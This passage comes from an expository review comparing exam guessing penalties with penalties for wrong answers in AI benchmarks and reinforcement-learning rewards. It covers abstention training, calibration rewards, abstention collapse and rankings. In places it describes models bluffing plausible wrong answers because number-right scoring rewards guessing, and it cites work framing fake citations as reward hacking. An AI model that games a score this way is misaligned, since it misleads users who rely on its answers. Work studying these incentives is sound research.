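These results may not describe the newest models. Kim and Jung tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 at only one penalty. The two models chose a wrong option on 10.2% and 19.4%, respectively, of the questions they had reliably solved. None of these studies covers the models that lead the current AA-Omniscience leaderboard. The leaderboard uses a single penalty, so its scores can't show whether those models would adjust to a different one.

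### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can also have a separate program decide whether to answer or abstain. The model gives an answer and a confidence level, and the program replaces the answer with an abstention if the confidence is below the threshold.

Wang and colleagues calculated how this would have changed the scores in RiskEval. They averaged results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, for penalties of 10 points or more and divided each score by 1+L, so an error loses just under a point. The external rule would have raised GPT-5-mini's score from -0.54 to -0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from -0.52 to -0.17.

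All ten models improved, but all still scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. The program applied the threshold correctly, but the models' reported confidence was much too high. Gemini 3 Flash reported 89% confidence on average, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points. If a model reports 95% confidence, a program that relies on that figure will allow an answer even with an 18-point penalty.

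Moon first tried to correct the models' confidence levels. Each model answered every question, and in a new conversation Moon asked it whether each answer was correct. Moon then used questions with known answers to convert the probability the model gave to "true" into the rate at which such answers had been right. The next table compares an external threshold on this corrected confidence with the models' own decisions when the prompt included the "I abstain" line. The gain is in points per 100 questions, with credit for abstaining.

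| Threshold | Answered by the models' own decision | Answered with the external threshold | Gain from the external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 6.7 |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 0.4 |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | 0.6 |

With the external threshold, the number of answers necessarily fell as the threshold rose, because the program compares the same estimate with a stricter standard. The gain was clear only at 50%. It probably came from answering more questions rather than from better choices about which to answer, since Moon found no clear difference in accuracy when both methods answered the same number.

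These results also depend on correcting the confidence levels with the same kinds of questions as the test. Half of the questions came from TriviaQA, a trivia set, and half from PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying popularity. When Moon made the correction using TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at the 75% threshold, the program answered 29% of the questions. It scored 7.1 points per 100 questions lower than the models' own decisions with the added line, and it also scored lower than always abstaining. Fewer than 75% of its answers were therefore right, although it had estimated a chance above 75% for each one.

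In the other direction, the program was cautious and beat the models' own decisions by 10.4 points per 100 questions at the 50% threshold. A developer can't rely on such a favorable mismatch, because users may ask about subjects on which the model's confidence is less accurate. The developer would need to test the correction on the kinds of questions users ask, and test it again when those questions change.

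## What happens when the penalty is part of a model's training reward

A benchmark score only measures a model, but reinforcement learning uses scores to change it. During training, the model produces replies, a program scores them, and each update makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scoring rule therefore shapes the model's behavior even if no prompt mentions the rule.

When answers can be checked automatically, developers usually give a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, as in number-right scoring. Researchers who want models to abstain have mostly tested a ternary reward, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer.

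### How the reward favors abstaining

A common training method samples several replies to the same question and compares each reply's score with the group's average. Replies that score above the average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. Suppose a model gives two right answers, four wrong answers and two abstentions. The table shows how far each reply's score is from the average.

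| Reply | No penalty | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +0.75 | +1.25 |
| Wrong answer | -0.25 | -0.75 |
| Abstention | -0.25 | +0.25 |

Without a penalty, the update discourages abstentions exactly as much as errors. With a one-point penalty, the group's average score is -0.25, so an abstention, which scores 0, is above average and becomes more likely. For a penalty of L points, this happens whenever the share of right answers among the attempts is below the answering threshold, L/(1+L). The update depends on how often the model is right, so the model doesn't have to be given the rule or report its confidence.

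*TIAR* (2026) proposes keeping the one-point penalty but making the reward for abstaining depend on how hard the question is. The reward ranges from 1 point when every sampled answer is wrong to -1 when every one is right. It is zero when half are right, so the threshold for answering stays at 50%, but the model gains more by abstaining on hard questions and loses more by abstaining on easy ones.

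### Eleven models told of the penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) first tested whether stating a penalty in the prompt would be enough. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, questions from GSM8K (grade-school math), MedQA (medical exams) and GPQA. The prompts told the model to maximize its expected score, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer.

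On MedQA, no model abstained on any of the 1,273 questions at any penalty, although the models got 6% to 36% of them wrong. With a 100-point penalty, even a 6% error rate loses about 5 points per question on average. Abstention also stayed near zero on GSM8K. On GPQA, which is harder, some models did abstain more when the penalty was higher. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of questions when the prompt stated no penalty and on 20.8% when the penalty was 100. That is still far too few, because answering at that penalty is worthwhile only with 99% confidence, and no model got more than about three quarters of the questions right.

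On one math problem with a 5-point penalty, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the question was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but then gave a wrong answer.

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override training that rewards giving any answer over giving none. Their results fit this conclusion, but they didn't compare models that differed only in their training, and the GPQA results show that prompts can have some effect. They also tested only models from 2024 and 2025.

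### Training with different penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues then trained small models with the ternary reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. In each set of experiments, they trained a separate copy of the model for each penalty and kept nearly everything else the same.

The first experiments used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained without a penalty, almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, errors fell below 2%, and the models abstained on 5% to 10% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on every puzzle.

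The model with a 10-point penalty nearly did the same. Its abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97% after about 80 training steps, then fell to 10% by step 300. It kept abstaining on more than 95% of the hard puzzles.

The next table gives the results for a larger model on difficult competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Each model attempted 2,538 problems 16 times.

| Training penalty | Answering threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
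|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 had the best results, removing nearly half of the errors while losing less than one right answer per 100 problems. Raising it from 5 to 10 removed only 2.5 more errors per 100 problems and lost 19 right answers. That is still a gain if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but it is a poor trade if the developer chose the penalty arbitrarily.

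Mohamadi and colleagues checked whether the models abstained on the right problems by looking at how often the model trained without a penalty solved them. It got 88.5% right overall, but only 34% on the problems where the one-point model usually abstained. On those where the 10-point model usually abstained, it got 75% right. Most of the 10-point model's abstentions were therefore on problems that a similar model could solve, but a 75% chance of being right is well below the 91% needed to make answering worthwhile under a 10-point penalty.

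Abstaining led to a larger loss of correct answers on medical questions, because the model was less accurate on them. A 1.7-billion-parameter model got 50% of them right without a penalty. With a penalty of 1, it answered 54% and got 59% of those right. With a penalty of 5, it answered only 7% and got 87% of those right. The pattern was similar on MedQA, whose questions are much longer than those in training.

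With a penalty of 10, the medical model abstained on 99.6% of the questions. This may have been close to the best policy for such a large penalty, since none of the medical models reached 91% accuracy on the questions they answered.

### One model for every penalty

A developer who trains a separate model for each penalty has to choose the penalties in advance, but an open rubric requires one model that can adjust to whatever penalty the prompt states. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train such a model by drawing a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 at random for each math problem and including it in the prompt.

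This model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separate models. It also did slightly worse than a model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five values. If a model ignores the number in the prompt, its average reward is the same as under that constant penalty. Training can therefore improve the score a lot by teaching the model one reasonable level of caution, even if the model doesn't learn to use the number.

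Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from Wu, Tam and colleagues, had even less success in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They used the prompt from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and drew thresholds at random between 0% and 100%. After training on math problems, the model abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the stated threshold. It abstained too often even at 0%, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

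Wu and colleagues blame the noise that random thresholds add to training. The size of the penalties may also have contributed. A threshold of 99% means a 99-point penalty, and if every threshold from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the average penalty is infinite. A model that ignores the threshold would then do best by being very cautious.

Moon fine-tuned a model on example decisions instead of rewards, using thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model didn't generalize well either. With a threshold of 50%, it answered 31% of questions, but with a threshold of 30%, which is more lenient and wasn't used in training, it answered only 17%. With a threshold of 75%, it answered 1%. After Moon added a line asking for a reply of a few words, it answered at least 93%.

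### Rewarding accurate confidence

Wu and colleagues had more success when the model always answered and also stated its confidence, c, and a program applied the threshold. They rescaled the ternary reward so that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and an abstention earns 2t - 1, where t is the threshold. Averaging this over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

right answer: 2c - c²

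wrong answer: -c²

For example, a right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 points and a wrong one loses 0.81. This is the quadratic rule from probability marking, applied to a single stated confidence, so honest reporting again scores best on average. A model that accurately reports its chance p of being right averages p² points, so it also gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

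Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already reached the same formula by subtracting the squared error in confidence from the ordinary reward for a right answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They also show that a logarithmic penalty wouldn't work in place of the squared one. A model that was 50% sure of its answer and said so would average about -0.19 points, so it could do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would score zero.

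Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from some questions to create uncertainty. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The last two columns show averages over six other tests that the model had not trained on.

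| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on the questions it trained on, with little change in accuracy. On the other tests, ordinary training made calibration worse, while RLCR halved the original error to 21 points. That is still too large for a program that has to apply a 90% threshold.

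Wu and colleagues found a similar limit. On the 2024 AIME, a math contest, their method reduced calibration error from 22 points under ordinary training to 3. On SimpleQA's factual questions, the model's error was still 46 points, down from 82 before any training. They compare this result with leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini was also poorly calibrated, with an error of about 45 points. Their comparison of the confidence method with the stated-threshold method is imperfect, because the confidence method also used rescaled penalties and a different training algorithm.

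Mohamadi and colleagues compared an RLCR model with their own Reinforced Hesitation models on the MATH problems. They counted the RLCR model as answering only when its stated confidence met the threshold for a given penalty, and compared it with the Reinforced Hesitation model trained for that penalty.

| Penalty | RLCR: right / wrong | Separate model: right / wrong | Separate model's lead, points per 100 problems |
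|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.7% / 11.3% | 88.5% / 11.4% | -0.3 |
| 1 | 87.3% / 7.4% | 87.6% / 6.3% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 80.9% / 5.8% | 85.8% / 6.1% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 80.9% / 5.8% | 81.8% / 5.2% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 42.7% / 2.6% | 62.9% / 2.8% | 18.6 |

The large gap at the end is partly because the RLCR model is slightly underconfident. When the threshold rose from 83% to 91%, the program withheld another 41% of the model's answers. About 92% of those were right, so giving them would have gained about 6 points per 100 problems, a third of the gap. Correcting the model's stated confidence could recover some of those points, and a developer would then need one model instead of five.

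### When a model learns to abstain on everything

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that the ternary reward can also teach a model to abstain on questions it could answer almost perfectly. Suppose half the training questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. With a penalty of 3, answering gains an average of 0.6 points on an easy question and loses an average of 2.2 on a hard one. The best policy is to answer only the easy half, which averages 0.3 points per question.

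A model that answers everything averages -0.8 points. If it can't yet reliably tell easy questions from hard ones, training updates from the hard ones make it less likely to answer any question, including the easy ones. As it stops answering, its average reward rises from -0.8 toward zero, so a developer watching the reward would see steady improvement.

The model then has trouble recovering. If it answers with probability a, the push from the reward is proportional to

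a(1-a)(1+L)(p-t)

where p is its chance of being right and t is the threshold. The factor a(1-a) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand tries. At that rate, a group of eight replies will nearly always be eight abstentions, which all score zero and leave nothing to compare.

The collapse can still happen when developers add a term to the reward that pulls the model back toward its original behavior, as they often do. Che and colleagues prove that the usual version of this term contains the same factor, so its pull weakens along with the reward's.

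In their analysis, collapse can happen only if answering every question loses points on average, the model uses a shared mechanism to decide whether to answer different questions, and abstaining is one of the actions it trains on. A developer can check the first condition in advance by comparing the model's accuracy on the training questions with L/(1+L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. With the 9-point penalty suggested in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a model that gets fewer than 90% of the questions right is at risk.

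Che and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with trivia questions. Within ten updates, the model's median probability of answering 500 easy questions that were not part of the training fell from nearly 100% to below 1% in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. In a control run for each, without the reward updates from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. A larger model also collapsed within ten updates and began answering again only after more than 6,000 updates.

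Models don't always learn to refuse every question when answering them all would lose points. The models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained on medical questions with penalties of 2 and 5 were in that situation but still answered some questions, with high accuracy. One possible reason is that Che and colleagues made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first word, while Mohamadi and colleagues let models reason first. A model that has already worked on a problem has more information about whether it can solve it. Neither team tested this explanation.

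The training algorithm can also change the penalty's effect without the developer noticing. Some algorithms divide each score's distance from the group average by the spread of scores in the group. If seven of eight replies are abstentions and the eighth is wrong, the wrong reply's adjusted score is about -2.6 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A right answer in its place would get +2.6. When a model rarely answers, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering moves to 50%. A developer who set a 9-point penalty would then be training the model to answer even when it is only 60% sure.

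To avoid both problems, Che and colleagues recommend that the model answer every question during training, as in the confidence methods, and that a program apply the threshold afterward. They also recommend giving right answers more weight than RLCR does, because its formula barely rewards improvement on questions the model nearly always gets wrong. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. But they read the confidence from the model's internal activity and didn't test whether the method works when the model states its confidence in words.

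## Where the comparison between examinees and models fails

Exam boards and AI researchers can use the same scoring formula for different purposes. An exam board deducts marks mainly to estimate more accurately what a person knows. AI researchers want accurate estimates too, but they also want models to give fewer false answers to the people who rely on them. Models also differ from students in how they adapt to a scoring rule, what kinds of questions they answer and how much testers can find out about them.

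### How the purpose changes the penalty

An examiner who wants to stop blind guesses from raising scores needs an answering threshold equal to the chance that a blind guess is right, which depends only on the number of options. A threshold meant to reduce harmful errors depends instead on how much worse a false answer is than no answer, which the tester has to decide. In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, likewise treats the threshold as a design decision that mathematics can't settle, and recommends publishing rankings at a range of thresholds.

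| Where the rule applies | Penalty, if a right answer earns 1 | Answering threshold | Chance that a blind guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams with five to three options, neutral penalty | 1/4 to 1/2 | 20% to 33% | 20% to 33% |
| True-false exams, neutral penalty | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| AA-Omniscience | 1 | 50% | near 0% |
| Ravikumar's rescoring of SimpleQA | 1 and 2 | 50% and 67% | near 0% |
| Open rubrics in the *Nature* article | 1, 3 and 9 | 50%, 75% and 90% | near 0% |

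On both Brazil's true-false papers and AA-Omniscience, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A blind guess breaks even on average in Brazil because it is right half the time, but it loses nearly a full point on AA-Omniscience because it is almost always wrong. Certainty-based marking has thresholds of 67% and 80%, but these are for choosing between levels of certainty, not for deciding whether to answer. It therefore gives little evidence about what people do when they should leave a question blank unless they are 75% sure.

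Budescu and Bar-Hillel's proof that answering never lowers the expected score does not cover the larger penalties that AI researchers propose. Someone who finds two options equally likely should answer under a neutral penalty, but should abstain if the penalty makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. Many omissions that lose marks on an exam would therefore be correct under the larger penalties.

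Overconfidence loses many more points when the penalty is harsher than neutral. Most of the exam research is about people who answer too few questions, so it is a poor guide to models that answer too many.

### Guesses on open questions

Few people use a chatbot to answer multiple-choice questions. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, report that 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 were multiple-choice. They estimate that at most about 7% of ChatGPT queries ask for anything similar, such as comparing or evaluating given answers.

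Blind guesses on open questions almost never succeed, so formula scoring loses its original purpose on them. But the incentive to guess remains, because a model's guesses are rarely blind. Kalai and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA's short factual questions. They ran each model without a scoring rule and again after telling it in the prompt that only right answers earn credit.

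| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, only right answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, only right answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With the second prompt, GPT-5-mini gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions but only about 6 more right answers. If its other answers stayed equally accurate, about 9% of the added answers were right. The added answers raised the model's score under number-right scoring, but would have lowered it on average with a penalty of just over a tenth of a point per wrong answer.

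Exam designers wanted people to answer from partial knowledge. AI researchers use the same formula, but they often want to prevent plausible answers based on weak partial knowledge, because users can't tell them from well-founded ones. The exam precedent therefore gives little support for penalizing such answers heavily.

Open questions also allow replies that an answer sheet doesn't. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that is unsure of a birthday and says "sometime in autumn" instead of naming a date. They acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained is too crude for such replies. Elimination scoring is the nearest exam equivalent, since it gives credit for narrowing down the possibilities, but it needs a fixed list of options.

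### How models adapt to a score

A student reads the scoring rule and decides when to guess. A model can become more or less willing to guess without being told the rule, because developers use scores to build and choose models. In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues write that developers in effect optimize benchmark scores throughout their work, including when they choose training data, architectures and algorithms.

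A developer who keeps the highest-scoring version of a model and builds on it may carry its willingness to guess into later versions. Exams also select people, but admitting an applicant who guesses freely doesn't make the next year's applicants guess more. Exam research mostly treats omitted answers as a source of error in measuring knowledge, whereas in model development the scoring rule can lead a model to abstain, as it did when researchers trained copies of one model with different penalties.

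Findings about examinees who misunderstand instructions are less relevant to models, because a training reward works even without instructions. The choice of penalty matters more in training, however. A bad choice misranks some candidates in an exam, but in training it can make the model abstain on questions it could answer.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives another reason why number-right scoring could do more harm to models than to students. People learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, in what the preprint calls "the school of hard knocks", where someone who makes up birthdays, for example, is soon embarrassed. Most tests of models, however, reward guessing. If this is right, the College Board could drop its penalty without making students bluff in later life, and its decision is weak evidence about whether AI benchmarks should do without one.

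The contrast is probably too sharp, because developers also train models for qualities that benchmarks don't measure. Ravikumar considers the objection that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have already made models abstain more appropriately by training them for honesty, without any change to the main benchmarks. GPT-5-mini seems to be an example, since OpenAI released it even though its abstentions put its SimpleQA accuracy below o4-mini's.

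Ravikumar replies that honesty training narrows the gap but doesn't close it, and distinguishes three decisions that a scoring rule might affect: how developers reward a model during training, how they compare finished models, and how cautious they make a product for its users. A penalty on a benchmark directly affects only the comparison. It affects training only if developers also train on the benchmark's questions or use its results to choose their methods. Exam boards don't have to make these distinctions because they never train the candidates.

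### Fairness to models and users

Two objections to exam penalties are that they make candidates anxious and that they lower the scores of cautious people, who are more often women. Balepur and colleagues dismiss the concern about anxiety for AI, writing that "it is fine to stress LLMs". *Check The Scoreboard* also says that language models don't experience test anxiety. A model doesn't lose a university place when it gets a lower score than it deserves either, so the injustice to the test-taker that is central to the human debate has no obvious counterpart for models.

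Differences in willingness to answer can still change rankings. Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight models with penalties of 1 and 2 points for wrong answers. GPT-4o was second in accuracy but sixth with a 1-point penalty, below Claude 3 Haiku, which had answered only a quarter of the questions. With a 2-point penalty, Claude 3 Sonnet rose from seventh in accuracy to first. All eight models scored below zero under both penalties, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher.

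As in Powers and Brennan's rescoring of AP exams, the test-takers might have answered differently if they had known the new rule.

As with exams, whether such a change in rank is unfair depends on what the score is for. A company choosing a model cares about its caution as well as its knowledge, because users will encounter both. The company may therefore want a score that is lower for models that guess too much.

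That reasoning holds only if the model is equally cautious in the test and in use. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell from 63% to under 2% when the prompt changed, so a ranking under an unstated scoring rule partly reflects how cautious developers happened to make their models. On accuracy, o4-mini ranked above GPT-5-mini without a stated rule and below it with one. In a close human parallel, Baldiga's female participants gained more than the men when everyone had to answer every question, because their earlier scores had understated their knowledge more.

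Psychologists have a formal test for this kind of distortion. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, where X is the score, ξ the ability and g the group,

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

If women omit more questions than men with the same knowledge and lose marks as a result, the scores fail this condition as a measure of knowledge. The scores of two models with the same knowledge but different levels of caution would fail it too.

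Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that test designers calibrate exams on a human population, so a model's score can't count as a measure of the same trait until someone has checked that the test works the same way for models. Human findings about reliability and validity are therefore weaker evidence about models. For example, even if formula scores predict students' grades, they may not predict how useful a model will be. The expected-score calculation still applies to models because it doesn't depend on what the test measures.

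Vietnamese exams offer some evidence that difficulty doesn't carry over from people to models. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) compares the average marks of human candidates with those of models on 18 official exams, and finds that a model's mark was nearly independent of how well the candidates did. This may be partly because the strongest models got full marks on eight of the exams, which left little room for their scores to vary. Still, Frary advises using formula scoring on tests where many people can't eliminate any option, and applying that advice to models requires knowing which questions are hard for them, which data from students may not show.

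Penalties can also affect a model's users unequally. Ravikumar gives the example of a model that abstains more often on medical questions in Swahili than in English. If it knows less in Swahili, abstaining is appropriate, though Swahili speakers still get less help. If it abstains more on equally difficult questions, it may be too cautious in Swahili. Ravikumar recommends comparing accuracy on answered questions of matched difficulty. If the Swahili answers were more accurate than the English ones, the model probably had a higher confidence threshold for answering in Swahili.

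### What testers can find out about a model

An exam board usually sees one answer sheet per candidate, and people who answer a question again may remember their first attempt. A tester can ask a model the same question many times in separate conversations, with different instructions, and can often read the probabilities it assigns to possible answers.

To reduce errors, Kalai and colleagues had the model answer each question twice and then judge whether the two answers agreed. If they didn't, the method returned "I don't know". The table shows how this affected accuracy when the prompt stated no rule, and how it affected the average score per question when the prompt stated a 1-point penalty.

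| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Score with penalty | Score with penalty and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check improved every score under a stated penalty, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. It mainly catches answers that change between attempts, so a model with a consistent false belief will pass it, much as a misinformed student will give the same wrong answer on every exam.

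A tester can measure a model's accuracy with abstention forbidden, then separately measure how well it chooses when to abstain. A program outside the model can also apply the confidence threshold for answering, which removes differences in willingness to answer but not errors in the model's confidence. These methods weaken the argument that a penalty inevitably mixes caution with knowledge.

Heavy penalties worsen a problem found in human exams, where a faulty answer key can turn a right answer into a penalized one, as on NEET. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU. If each of those errors meant a wrong key, a model that was right every time would average 0.91 points per question with a penalty of a third of a point, but only 0.35 with a 9-point penalty. Some of the errors are ambiguities instead, so this is an upper estimate of the damage. An answer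 key accurate enough for an exam may still be too inaccurate for a test with a 90% threshold.

### Users who don't state a penalty

Exam candidates know they are taking an exam and how the examiner will score it. People who ask a chatbot a question seldom say how sure it should be before answering. Kalai and colleagues concede in the *Nature* article that this makes tests without a stated rule more realistic. A model could follow every threshold in a benchmark and still be too cautious, or not cautious enough, when somebody asks about an elevator's capacity.

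According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify by how much. Any penalty above zero for a wrong answer fits that ranking. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests with unstated penalties suited to each situation could measure whether a model recognizes how serious an error would be, but they note that assessing different harms is difficult.

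Exam research offers no ready solution, because medical exams have much the same problem. There is little direct evidence that candidates who judge well when to leave a question blank are also careful with patients.

### The case for the precedent

The best argument for using exams as a precedent is that incentives affect guessing in both people and models, though in different ways. When wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing raises scores whether the test-taker works this out, learns it from a coach or acquires the habit through training.

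Penalties made people omit more questions in Baldiga's experiment, and training with penalties likewise made models abstain more. The College Board's 1953 worry about vague advice applies especially well to models, since GPT-5-mini and o4-mini swapped places in the ranking once the prompt stated the scoring rule.

Evidence from human exams supports telling models how a test scores errors. It also suggests that they will guess less if training rewards abstaining more than answering wrongly. It doesn't show that a model will follow an exact confidence threshold, and many people don't follow one either.

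### The case against it

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the comparison with people altogether. They argue that a guess is an answer that could have been withheld, but a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has to produce some continuation of the text. They also argue that its probabilities reflect patterns in language and not an awareness of what it knows. "I don't know" would then be another learned phrase, and a penalty could change how often a model produces it without making the model better at detecting when it lacks the answer.

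One paper proposes an external "Licensing Oracle" that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. The paper reports that the oracle never abstained wrongly in its experiments, and concludes that only such external checks can eliminate hallucinations.

The SimpleQA results count against the strongest version of this argument. Without a stated rule, GPT-5-mini was right on about 43% of the questions it answered, but only about 9% of the extra answers it gave under the second prompt were right. Its abstentions therefore depended on some signal of which answers were likely to be wrong, and a scoring rule can use that signal whether or not it amounts to self-knowledge.

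Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument is more convincing for errors that come with no warning signal, which a penalty can't teach a model to avoid. But their oracle can confirm only facts in its store, and its success doesn't show that incentives are useless. Kalai and colleagues claim only that better incentives would reduce hallucinations, not eliminate them.

The penalties in exams such as NEET and the old SAT are small, so decades of testing with them don't support heavy penalties for confident mistakes. It is misleading to use these exams to justify the size of an AI penalty or to predict its effects.

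The comparison also doesn't show how much incentives contribute to models' false answers. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for not abstaining, but don't separate them empirically. It proposes comparing a model's replies to questions about real but obscure things with its replies to questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but the honest reply differs, so a tester can check whether the model's behavior changes even though its knowledge is about the same.
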